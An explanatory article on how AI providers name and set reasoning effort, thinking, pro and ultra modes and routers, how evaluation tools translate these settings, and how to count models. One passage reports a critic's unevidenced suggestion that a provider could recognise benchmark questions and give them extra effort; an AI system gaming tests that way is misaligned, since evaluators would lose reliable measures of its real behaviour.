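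Even within one company, the same level can have two names. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, the level above high was called "extra" in the Claude app and "xhigh" in its coding tool, according to the announcement.

### Which levels exist, and which one applies by default

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject `none`, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept it. GPT-5 Pro accepts only `high`, according to Microsoft. Claude Opus 4.6 has a `max` level but no `xhigh`. Claude Sonnet 5.5 won't let developers disable thinking in the usual way, but it accepts `between_tools`, a mode in which it skips the initial thinking and writes short progress notes between tool calls. This mode works only at high effort or below.

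If a request leaves out the effort level, the provider's default applies. UK AISI's list of defaults covers nearly the whole scale:

| Default effort | Examples |
|---|---|
| none | Mistral Medium (April 2026 version) |
| minimal | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| low | Grok 4.3 |
| medium | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| high | Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| max | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |

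A tester who left the effort field empty for every model would compare Kimi K3 at its highest setting to a Mistral model with thinking off.

Defaults also change between versions of a model. Claude Opus 5 and earlier Opus models default to high, but Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so a request without an effort level runs one level lower on the new model. A developer who changes only the model name in such a request changes both the weights and the effort level, and can't tell which one caused a difference in the results. The new model may not do less work at medium than the old one did at high, because the two models' levels may not correspond.

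The default for thinking can change too. A request to Sonnet 4.6 that doesn't mention thinking gets a direct answer, while the same request to Sonnet 5 or 5.5 gets adaptive thinking. If the developer set a token limit just large enough for direct answers, the thinking may use so much of it that the new model's reply is cut short.

Sources disagree about the default effort level for the same model. Microsoft gives `none` as the default for GPT-5.1, while UK AISI lists medium. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives high, while UK AISI lists "adaptive", which leaves the choice to the model. The sources may be describing different services or dates, but a developer can avoid depending on the default by always setting the level explicitly.

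The companies also give different advice on switching models. OpenAI recommends keeping the current effort level where the new model supports it, and replacing `none` with `low` where it doesn't. Anthropic recommends testing a range of levels again for each new model. This takes more work, but without it a developer can't know whether an old setting still suits a model with recalibrated levels.

### What Inspect loses in translation

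Testers who compare several companies' models usually want one command that works for all of them. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running AI evaluations, accepts seven labels from `none` to `max` and converts them to whatever each provider supports. The upper six labels become:

| Label in Inspect | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (token budget) | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
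|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | low | 2,048 | low | low | high |
| low | low | 4,096 | low | low | high |
| medium | medium | 10,000 | medium | high | high |
| high | high | 16,000 | high | high | high |
| xhigh | high | 32,000 | high | max | high |
| max | max | 32,000 | high | max | high |

Different effort labels often map to the same setting. If a tester runs Gemini 4 Argon at high, xhigh and max, Inspect requests the same level all three times. The scores would probably be close, and a chart of them could suggest that extra effort had stopped helping, even though Inspect never requested any.

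The provider may then convert the label again. DeepSeek's service currently runs low-effort requests to V4 Pro at high effort, so every label from `minimal` to `high` produces the same setting. In one multi-agent version of Grok, the effort setting controls how many agents work together.

The label `none` is particularly unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 always thinks, so Inspect leaves out the instruction and the model reasons at its usual level. For Sonnet 5.5, Inspect substitutes `between_tools`. On some services that host other companies' models, such as Groq, Inspect sends no effort value and the default applies. A result labelled "none" may therefore come from a model that reasoned at medium effort.

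OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives developers access to many companies' models, adds another complication. For models that need a budget, it calculates one from the limit on total output:

budget = `max_tokens` × ratio, with a minimum of 1,024 and a maximum of 128,000

The thinking budget is 0.5 of the output limit for "medium" and 0.8 for "high". At "high", an output limit of 10,000 tokens gives a thinking budget of 8,000, and a limit of 64,000 gives 51,200. Inspect would send the same model a budget of 16,000 when it contacts Anthropic directly. A tester who raised the output limit just to avoid truncated answers would also raise the thinking budget, without changing the effort setting.

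Some services ignore a setting without returning an error. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the service ignores a token limit on reasoning for Sonnet 5. Anthropic's own API rejects a thinking budget for that model, which alerts the developer. Inspect handles several such cases better by logging a warning, and readers can work out from its published tables which setting a provider received.

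### How Claude Code's default changed in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, uses the same API as outside developers. Its requests include an effort level, which is the tool's default unless the user chooses another.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users then complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model at medium effort was only slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. On 4 March Anthropic made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and explained the change in a message inside the product.

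Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, with notices at startup and a new effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the old default. It called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". The model's weights stayed the same throughout, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* points out. The API did not change either, so developers who sent requests directly at high effort still got high effort.

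Accounts of the change differ slightly. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, dated it to 3 March and described the new default as "Medium effort (85)". The number suggests a finer scale behind the named levels.

Anthropic changed the default again on 16 April, when it released Opus 4.7 with a Claude Code default of xhigh. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* said that existing users who hadn't set a level would move up automatically. Someone who adopted each new Opus model and never changed the setting would have gone from high to medium, back to high and then to xhigh in about six weeks. With Opus 4.8 the default went back to high, which according to Anthropic used about as many tokens on coding as Opus 4.7's default. If Anthropic meant the Claude Code default, high on Opus 4.8 used about as many tokens as xhigh on Opus 4.7.

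Two other faults affected Claude Code during the same period, and neither involved the effort setting:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

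The bug came from a change meant to speed up resuming a session after more than an hour's break. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it kept doing so on every later turn. Claude continued to work without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

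The third fault was an instruction in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic found no harm in its first tests. In a later, broader set, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower on one evaluation with the instruction. Anthropic did not publish a corresponding figure for the lower effort default.

The dates help separate the effects of the three changes. Only the lower default was active from 4 to 25 March, so it is the only change that could explain complaints from those weeks. From 26 March to 7 April it overlapped with the bug, and an individual user would have had trouble telling their effects apart. Anthropic had fixed both earlier problems by the time the new prompt took effect.

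One reported decline began before the default changed. Stella Laurenzo, a user, found in an audit that thinking had already become about 67% shallower by late February. In reply, Cherny pointed to the introduction of adaptive thinking on 9 February, but also to a setting that kept Claude's reasoning out of locally stored transcripts, which could make it look as if the model was thinking less. According to InfoQ, the audit covered 234,760 tool calls and also found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. This shift is consistent with lower effort, but lost reasoning could have a similar effect.

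Maier (2026), in *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs*, compares the change to selling a smaller chocolate bar in the same wrapper, because Anthropic reduced the work done by an existing product while keeping its name and price the same. Anthropic announced the change in the product, so Maier goes too far in describing such changes as invisible in this case, although users could not tell from the model's name that anything had changed. Maier also quotes a plan to test high effort as the default for Teams and Enterprise customers. Two people using the same tool and model could then get different amounts of work depending on their contracts.

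Maier also argues that public benchmarks could not detect such a change, because a company could recognise test questions and give them more effort. He offers no evidence that Anthropic did this. Even without this, a benchmark run through the API at a stated effort level would have missed the change because it happened in Claude Code.

### What to record

A result from March 2026 that names only "Claude Code with Opus 4.6" could come from high or medium effort. For another person to reproduce a setting, the record needs at least five pieces of information:

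| Information | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and date | `claude-opus-5-5`, Anthropic API, 3 December 2026 |
| Effort level sent to the provider | `medium` for the whole conversation |
| Mode | adaptive thinking |
| Token limit | 64,000 per response, reached in 2 of 500 |
| Tokens actually used | 7,400 output tokens on average, including thinking |

Some identifiers, such as `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`, contain a date, but `claude-sonnet-5-5` does not, so the tester has to note when the run took place. For a product like Claude Code, the tester also has to record the software version, because an update can change the system prompt.

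The effort level should be the value the provider received after any translation. One value may not be enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic let developers change effort during a conversation on some models. With OpenAI's method, the effort field in the original request stays the same and a later item overrides it, so someone who saved only that field would record the wrong level from then on.

The mode includes whether thinking was on and, for recent OpenAI models, whether the request used standard or pro mode, which developers select separately from effort. The token limit matters because a model can run out of tokens before it finishes answering. OpenAI's API marks these responses as incomplete, so testers can count them separately from wrong answers.

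The number of tokens used is the only one of the five that measures what the model did rather than what someone asked it to do. OpenAI's API reports reasoning tokens separately with each response. With these counts, a tester would see if a GPT-5.6 model skipped reasoning at high effort, and might notice that DeepSeek V4 Pro was reasoning just as much at "low" as at "high".

Even a complete record doesn't let a second tester reproduce the answers word for word. Models choose tokens partly at random, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both reject the temperature setting that testers have traditionally used to reduce randomness. To check a result, the second tester has to run the same configuration many times and compare averages.

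## Effort levels, thinking modes, pro modes and routers told apart

In a model menu, "High", "Thinking", "Pro", "Auto" and "Mini" look like labels of the same kind, but they refer to different kinds of change. Some affect only the text a model receives or the number of times it runs, while others send the request to different weights. Variants fall into four groups:

| What changes | Common names | Example |
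|---|---|---|
| The prompt or template | effort level, thinking on or off | GPT-5.6 Sol at `low` and at `max` |
| The number of runs or agents behind one answer | pro, ultra, multi-agent | GPT-5.6 Sol in standard and in pro mode |
| The model that receives the request | router, auto, fallback | GPT-5.1 Auto |
| The weights | size, version, checkpoint (a saved set of weights) | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna |

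Suppose a company wants to check a 40-page contract for contradictions. At a higher effort level, the same model reasons about the contract for longer. In pro mode, the service might have the model check the contract several times and combine the results. A router might send the contract to a large model and a later request for a synonym to a small one. If the company replaces GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, it is using a model with different weights, even if every setting stays the same.

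One name can contain labels from two groups. In "o3-mini-high", "mini" refers to the weights and "high" apparently to the effort level.

The groups also overlap, as in the version of Grok whose effort setting controls the number of agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that in a coding product, Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes started subagents to review its own work at levels such as `xhigh` and `max`. Subagents are further model instances that each handle part of a task. Claude Fable 5.1 did not do this on the same tasks. A developer who changes only the effort field may therefore also change the number of agents, and subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost.

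Identifiers don't reliably show which group an option belongs to. Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that costs twice as much per token, and on most platforms developers select it with a `speed` field. On Microsoft Foundry, the same mode has its own identifier, `claude-fable-5-2-fast`, so counting models by identifier gives one more on Foundry than on Anthropic's own API.

### GPT-5 as a system of models

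When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the name referred to several models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, `gpt-5-main`, for most questions and a reasoning model, `gpt-5-thinking`, for harder ones. A router chose between them for each request based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and any explicit instruction from the user, such as "think hard about this".

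OpenAI kept training the router on data from real use, including when users switched models, which answers people preferred and whether answers were correct. The router could therefore change while both models stayed the same, so a question that went to `gpt-5-main` one month might go to `gpt-5-thinking` the next. Users who reached their usage limits got a mini version of each model.

In the API, "GPT-5" meant only the reasoning model, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains. Developers who wanted ChatGPT's non-reasoning model had to request `gpt-5-chat-latest`. It cost the same per token as GPT-5, but its reference page, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Chat*, lists a context window of 128,000 tokens and a maximum output of 16,384, compared with 400,000 and 128,000 for GPT-5. A benchmark run on GPT-5 through the API therefore did not test the non-reasoning model, which produced many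 of the answers that ChatGPT users saw under the same name.

GPT-5 had variants in all four groups. The API's effort levels, from `minimal` to `high`, changed how much the reasoning model thought. In ChatGPT, `gpt-5-thinking-pro` was `gpt-5-thinking` with "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute", so despite its separate name it belongs with the variants that run the model several times. The router chose among models, and the mini and nano versions were smaller models.

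### Whether the two GPT-5 models shared weights

Neither the system card nor the developer announcement says that `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking` shared weights, and OpenAI's wording suggests that they did not. The card says OpenAI planned to integrate their capabilities "into a single model" in the near future, which implies they were not yet one model. It also presents them as successors to two separate models, GPT-4o and o3.

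OpenAI told developers that ChatGPT's non-reasoning model was "a different model" from GPT-5 at minimal effort. This is the clearest evidence that the two were not one set of weights with reasoning turned up or down. If they had been, GPT-5 at minimal effort should have been much the same as the non-reasoning model.

Test scores cannot show whether `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` have different weights. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, `gpt-5-thinking` answered 55% correctly without web access and `gpt-5-main` answered 46%. Either different weights or different amounts of reasoning could produce this gap.

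The two models may still have had a common origin. A developer can copy a partly trained model and train each copy for a different purpose, which makes their weights differ. Creative Strategies, an analyst firm, claims in *What's up with ChatGPT & GPT-5?* that GPT-5 Chat is a fine-tuned version of similar size to GPT-5, but gives no source. The two had the same price and the same knowledge cutoff, 30 September 2024. This is weak evidence for a common origin, since a company can charge the same for unrelated models. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the architectures of the model, router and system as undisclosed.

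Some websites state that GPT-5 had a single set of weights. Brain Drip describes one set with a learned routing mechanism inside it. CometAPI, which sells access to models, writes that the Fast, Thinking and Pro modes in ChatGPT share the same weights. Neither cites evidence. CometAPI's claim fits Thinking and Pro, because OpenAI described Pro as a setting of the thinking model, but it conflicts with what OpenAI told developers about the fast model.

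Latent Space's *GPT-5's Router* suggests that the difference between a "unified model" and a "unified system" matters little, because any service with reasoning and non-reasoning modes contains a router, and only its "thickness" varies. The article compares the GPT-5 router to a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer of a model sends a token to only some of its weights. The difference does seem unimportant to a user who just wants a good answer.

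But the article also gives a good reason to distinguish a router that chooses between models from the experts inside a single model. If GPT-5 consists of a router, a fast model and a reasoning model, any of the three can cause a bad answer, and engineers can fix one without changing the others. The experts inside a single model share one set of weights, which engineers normally train and test as a whole. A tester trying to find out why an answer got worse therefore needs to know which arrangement produced it.

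### Two layers of choice in GPT-5.1

With GPT-5.1, the fast model gained some ability to reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before responding, and GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted how long it thought. GPT-5.1 Auto continued to route each request to one of these two models.

A request to Auto could therefore go through two decisions. The router first picked a model, and if it picked Instant, that model then decided whether to think. A user who saw an answer with reasoning could not infer that the router had chosen Thinking.

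Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, had wondered whether the new ability meant that OpenAI was giving up the router. In a post with the same title as the addendum, he found the arrangement even more confusing than GPT-5's. He noted that developers could not use Auto through the API.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 for developers* introduced the effort level `none`, which makes the model "behave like a non-reasoning model". The phrase "GPT-5.1 without thinking" could therefore refer either to Instant answering a question it classified as easy or to the API model set to `none`.

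The Thinking model could make large adjustments even at a fixed effort level. When OpenAI asked for a command that lists globally installed software packages, with both models at medium effort, GPT-5 used about 250 tokens and took 10 seconds, while GPT-5.1 used about 50 tokens and took 2 seconds.

The name "GPT-5 Instant" covered at least two versions with measurably different behaviour. In the addendum, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two of them, labelled `aug15` and `oct3`. In one set of tests, the new model did better than `aug15` in every category of disallowed content, but slightly worse than `oct3` in four categories.

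OpenAI continued to update Instant separately in 2026. It changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026), and in May it replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). The simplest explanation for separate updates is that Instant had its own weights, although a company can also change a model's style through its system prompt.

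Routers may also switch models for reasons other than difficulty. The Decoder notes that ChatGPT used GPT-5.2 Instant when people ran out of credits for heavier models, which happened especially often on the free plan. Anthropic offers developers a fallback for Claude Fable 5.2 that can retry a request on an older model, such as Claude Opus 5, if a safety classifier declines it. The fallback model does not receive Fable 5.2's earlier reasoning.

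OpenAI can also change who gets the router. On 11 December 2025, it removed automatic switching to a reasoning model for users of the Free and Go plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Their requests then went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default. A free user who asked the same hard question before and after that date could get answers from two different models without changing any settings.

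By late 2026, ChatGPT's menu had come closer to the single model that OpenAI planned in 2025. Every thinking level under GPT-6 except Pro now uses GPT-6 Sol. On the Free and Go plans, GPT-5.6 Luna gives both the default answers and those under "Think". Judging by OpenAI's model names, users on those plans also now choose between a quick and a considered answer by changing a setting rather than the model.

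### Pro mode: from identifier to parameter

OpenAI used to sell "pro" versions as separate models. The GPT-5 system card listed `gpt-5-thinking-pro` as the successor to o3 Pro, and pro versions later had their own API identifiers. One of these, `gpt-5.5-pro`, had its own dated snapshot from April 2026. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5.5 Pro* describes it as a "version of GPT-5.5" that uses more compute to think harder. This description doesn't establish whether the two had the same weights.

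With GPT-5.6, pro became a parameter. A developer keeps the same identifier, such as `gpt-5.6-sol`, and sets `reasoning.mode` to `pro`. OpenAI's *Model guidance* tells developers not to switch to a separate Pro identifier. It also advises them to start with the effort level they use in standard mode, since mode and effort are independent. If the developer doesn't set an effort level, GPT-5.6 runs at medium in both modes.

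The three GPT-5.6 models each have six effort levels, and each level can run in standard or pro mode, which makes 36 combinations instead of 18. Pro mode at `low` and standard mode at `max` both use extra computation, but in different ways, and neither is simply a higher setting than the other.

OpenAI describes pro mode only as "more model work" on a request, followed by a single final answer. It has not published how many runs this involves or how the service combines them. A majority vote is one possible method, and it shows why extra runs can help even if each run uses no more effort.

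Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly each time it runs. If the service runs it five times and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to about 68%. On a question where each run has only a 40% chance, the same vote lowers it to about 32%. Voting therefore makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. It can raise the average score if a test has more questions that the model tends to get right, as the consensus of 64 attempts did for o1 on the AIME.

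The switch to a parameter also changed how OpenAI charges for the extra work:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of 10,000 billed output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $180 | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard mode | $30 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, pro mode | $30 | $0.30 |

Pro mode on GPT-5.6 still costs more to use, because OpenAI bills all the tokens used to produce the answer at the standard rate. A pro request would have to produce 60,000 output tokens to cost $1.80. The new system gives testers more information, since the bill now reflects how much extra work the model did on a particular request. Older Pro identifiers keep their behaviour and prices, so both systems remain in use.

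Effort and mode are not independent in every respect. With GPT-6, OpenAI limits changes of effort partway through a conversation to standard, single-agent requests.

In ChatGPT's menu, "GPT-5.6 Sol Pro" appears to be Sol in pro mode, but "GPT-6 Pro" switches to a different model, Astra. OpenAI's help page does not specify whether Astra runs in standard or pro mode under that option.

### What resellers do with the parameter

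OpenRouter has turned the pro mode parameter back into separate listings. Its *GPT-5.6 Migration Guide* lists six entries for the family, including `gpt-5.6-sol` and `gpt-5.6-sol-pro`. A developer can call the pro listing directly or send the ordinary name with the mode set to `pro`, in which case OpenRouter reroutes the request to the pro listing. A leaderboard built from OpenRouter's catalogue could therefore show six models where OpenAI offers three.

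Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, has an OpenAI-compatible interface that accepts the `reasoning.mode` field but ignores it without returning an error, according to OpenRouter. A tester who requested pro mode there might publish a standard-mode score as a pro score, and would probably conclude that pro mode brings no improvement.

OpenRouter avoids this by sending pro requests only to OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, which both apply the setting. For models that do not support the field, it removes the field before forwarding the request. This keeps a developer's software working when a request falls back to another model, but the answer then comes without pro mode.

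### Ultra mode and subagents

OpenAI introduced ultra mode together with the `max` effort level in June 2026. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that `max` gives Sol the most time to reason, while ultra uses subagents to speed up complex work. `max` therefore changes how much a single agent thinks and ultra changes how many agents take part, although the two can look like neighbouring steps on one scale.

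Ultra is available in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI compares it to a beta feature in the API called multi-agent, in which one GPT-5.6 instance gives several subagents tasks to work on in parallel and combines their results. OpenAI recommends this for work that divides into independent parts. Four subagents could update four unrelated parts of a program at once, but they would be less useful for a long proof in which every step depends on the one before.

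Pro mode is meant for difficult problems where reliability matters more than speed. It takes longer than standard mode. Several subagents can instead finish a suitable task sooner, though they may use more tokens in total.

According to gmagazine, ultra runs four agents in parallel and raises the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%. That is about 28% fewer failures. Both scores would appear under the same model name, so each needs the mode listed beside it.

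Four agents can all be instances of one model, each with its own instructions and part of the task. Android Authority described ultra as an option for "running multiple models in parallel", which is misleading if readers take it to mean several sets of weights.

### Qwen splits a hybrid in two

While OpenAI was planning to merge its fast and reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen team split one model into two. The original Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in April 2025, could answer with or without thinking. In July the team released Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507. Willison's *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507* describes it as exclusively a non-reasoning model. A separate Thinking model followed. The two models have nearly identical names, but switching between them means loading different weights.

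The Qwen team said it had consulted the community and would train the two kinds of model separately to make each as good as possible. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reproduces the announcement. In its documentation, the team also credits "insights from further research".

Junyang Lin, a former leader of the team, later gave a fuller account in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. The team had wanted one model that supported several effort levels and could choose among them itself. Lin explains that finding the right training data was harder than making one checkpoint support both modes. Customers who use a direct model to label or rewrite large numbers of texts want short, cheap answers in a fixed format, while a thinking model should explore alternatives and spend more tokens on hard problems.

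Lin argues that if developers mix the data carelessly, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. Many business customers also wanted only the direct mode, for large batches of work.

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports only part of this argument, because hybrid training made their model's direct answers much longer but barely affected its accuracy in thinking mode. Their models were also far smaller than Qwen's.

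In Qwen's own tests, the new Instruct model scored much higher than the April version, but the team had also revised its training data, so the scores do not prove that the split caused the improvement. To isolate the split's effect, the team would have had to train a new hybrid on the improved data and compare all three models.

Other developers kept or adopted the hybrid approach, including those of GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, which Lin mentions. Lin thinks a merger succeeds only if the model has a smooth range of effort levels instead of two "awkwardly stitched personalities". Qwen seems to have returned to switchable models. Ning and colleagues list Qwen3.5 as having an on/off switch, and an automated reply on the vLLM forum, under *Warning while serving Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-FP8*, indicates that Qwen3.6 has one too.

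### Claude models that always think

Anthropic has kept thinking and direct answers in one model, but developers can no longer turn thinking off in some of its strongest models. The API returns an error at every effort level if a developer tries to disable thinking in Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, or in Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can still turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5, but only at high effort or below.

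These models still use adaptive thinking, so they do not necessarily reason at length before every answer. But developers can no longer turn thinking off, so a tester cannot measure Fable 5.2 in a guaranteed non-thinking mode. The closest substitute is to test it at low effort.

Developers had also turned off thinking by adding a line to the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating", which Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows. In Anthropic's tests, such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking when effort was set to medium or above, and the company advises developers to delete it and lower the effort level instead. A program that relied on the line to stay within a small token limit may now use the whole limit on thinking and return no visible text.

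## When two variants count as the same model

GPT-5.6 Sol has the same weights at `low` and `max`, but its behaviour can differ greatly between the two settings. People who agree on this may still disagree about whether these are one model or two, because they may count models by weights, by behaviour, or by weights and settings together.

### Published definitions

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

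Many official definitions go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose wording influenced the EU's AI Act. In 2019, the OECD defined a model as a representation of a system's environment. This fits a weather model better than a chatbot, which does not obviously represent anything. By 2024, the OECD described a model as a core component that a system uses to draw inferences, with parameters that usually stay fixed after deployment, but in the same document it also used the word for a mapping from inputs to outputs.

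Those two meanings can give different answers for effort settings. Write w for the weights, e for the effort instruction and x for the user's request. The output then depends on:

f_w(e, x)

If the effort setting e is part of the input, there is one function, f_w, and therefore one model. If only the user's request counts as input, each effort level gives a different function, such as f_w(low, x) or f_w(max, x), and so a different model. The computation is the same either way, and the disagreement is about whether e belongs to the model or to its input.

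Sun and colleagues propose defining a model narrowly as "trained parameters and their architecture", where the architecture specifies how to calculate with the parameters. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the parts. Prompts and temperature are not part of the model because they contain no trained parameters. Sun and colleagues do not discuss effort levels, but by the same reasoning, an effort instruction or a thinking budget is not part of the model either.

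Sun and colleagues first class safety filters as a borderline case, because a filter may have its own trained parameters, but later treat them as part of the system. They count adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an existing model, as part of the model. If a developer implemented a thinking mode with an adapter, switching it on would change the model, even if the user's switch looked just like Qwen3's.

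Under one proposed test, several trained parts count as one model if they work together on a single inference and are useless separately. A mixture of experts therefore counts as one model, but GPT-5's fast and reasoning models would not, since each can answer alone.

Developers use "model card" and "system card" more loosely. OpenAI switched from "model card" to "system card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic did so with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still called its Gemini 3 Pro document a model card, although it also covered the product's safety filters.

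### Counting by weights

The argument that all effort levels are one model has two premises:

1. A model is the function that its weights compute.
2. Changing the effort level changes only the input to that function.

One objection to the first premise is that users never interact with the weights alone. They use a product with a system prompt, a default effort level and perhaps tools. Philosophers make a related point when they ask what people are talking to when they use a chatbot. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the model as an abstract function defined by its architecture and weights. It reports three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives for not treating this function as the conversation partner: it is abstract, it doesn't change during the conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no single description fits. The last reason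 also applies to test scores, which depend on the setting.

Shared weights still matter to people who never handle them. Someone who steals the weights gets every effort level, and a developer who retrains them to fix a fault can change behaviour at every level. These are good reasons to have a word for the weights, and engineers already use "model".

The second premise seems to fail for thinking budgets and pro mode, because neither is just a different prompt. A budget lets the serving software end the reasoning, and pro mode may run the model several times.

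At every setting, the weights compute only next-token probabilities, and other software uses them to build the response. When a budget ends the reasoning, the same weights continue from the altered text. Each run in pro mode also uses those weights.

A drawback of this defence is that a function that only computes token probabilities has no benchmark score of its own. The score belongs to the function together with the software that turns its probabilities into answers.

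For closed models, the second premise also depends on what the developer discloses. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* confirms that the effort value becomes part of Claude's prompt, but that does not rule out other changes on Anthropic's servers.

### Counting by behaviour

The argument for counting some settings as separate models also has two premises:

1. What people evaluate and rely on is a model's behaviour.
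2. A change of setting can alter behaviour as much as a new release can.

There is plenty of evidence that variants of a model can perform and behave differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better on the HMMT mathematics competition with thinking on, though it also had a larger context window in that mode. According to Hallie, Claude at lower effort tends to ask the user for more context instead of spending tokens to work something out.

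Some researchers have proposed behavioural tests of identity. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, suggests that if an agent has a continuous identity, an observer should in theory be able to build a classifier that recognises it from its behaviour. Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) to decide whether a modified model is new by measuring how much its behaviour has changed, or a proxy for that change. Sun and colleagues object that this test leaves open what the model was before the modification. Their own definition specifies what a model is, but not how large a change creates a new one.

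The first premise is too simple because evaluators usually also want to predict how a model will behave after the test. A hospital that tries a model on 500 past cases wants to know how it will do on future patients. The results are useful partly because the same weights will process the new cases. If the supplier replaced the weights with others that had scored equally well, the hospital would have good reason to test again.

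A defender of the behavioural view could reply that the hospital still cares only about behaviour, including future behaviour, and that shared weights are just one way to predict it. Shared weights can also be a poor guide. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of 20 case reports on unusual model behaviour, describes a Llama model whose behaviour in English and Korean differed in kind, not only in degree. One case report can't show how common this is.

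But the Llama case also shows why counting models by behaviour quickly produces too many. If different behaviour meant a different model, users would change models by switching from English to Korean. Changing the system prompt, tools or temperature would also create a new model. According to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), even irrelevant details in a request can disrupt an agent's apparent continuity, and random sampling can produce inconsistent answers to the same request. Inkling's continuous effort setting would allow an unlimited number of models.

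Ignoring small differences in score does not give a consistent way to count models. Suppose two settings count as the same model if their scores are within 5 points, and a model's score rises by 3 points for every 0.1 of effort (both numbers are invented). Effort 0.5 and effort 0.6 are then the same model, and so are 0.6 and 0.7. But 0.5 and 0.7 are 6 points apart, so they count as different models even though both are the same model as 0.6.

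Fixed bands, such as one model below 0.5 and another from 0.5 up, would avoid the contradiction, but settings of 0.49 and 0.51 would then count as separate models despite behaving almost identically. Whether two settings count as the same model would also depend on the test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's Non-think and Think High modes are 62 points apart on HMMT, but only about 1 point apart on the factual questions of SimpleQA-Verified.

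Large differences in behaviour are therefore a strong reason to test settings separately, but a poor way to count models.

### Naming the weights and the configuration

Another approach is to treat the weights and their configuration as a pair. It also rests on two premises:

1. Every result comes from particular weights in a particular configuration.
2. The purpose of the result determines which parts of the configuration people need to know.

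"GPT-5.6 Sol" and "GPT-5.6 Sol at `max` in pro mode" can then both be correct descriptions, but the shorter one leaves out information that some readers need:

| Purpose | What a record should name |
|---|---|
| Protecting the model from theft | weights |
| Comparing test scores | weights, effort, mode, tools, token limit |
| Judging what the public could misuse | weights, strongest available setting, safeguards, fallback model |
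| Estimating a bill | identifier, effort, mode, speed option, typical token use |

Philosophers have reached a similar position on a different question. Jones and colleagues (2026), cited by Beckmann and Butlin, argue that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. Sun and colleagues also treat the line between model and system as a means to an end, and recommend revising or abandoning it if it stops matching real differences in control or responsibility.

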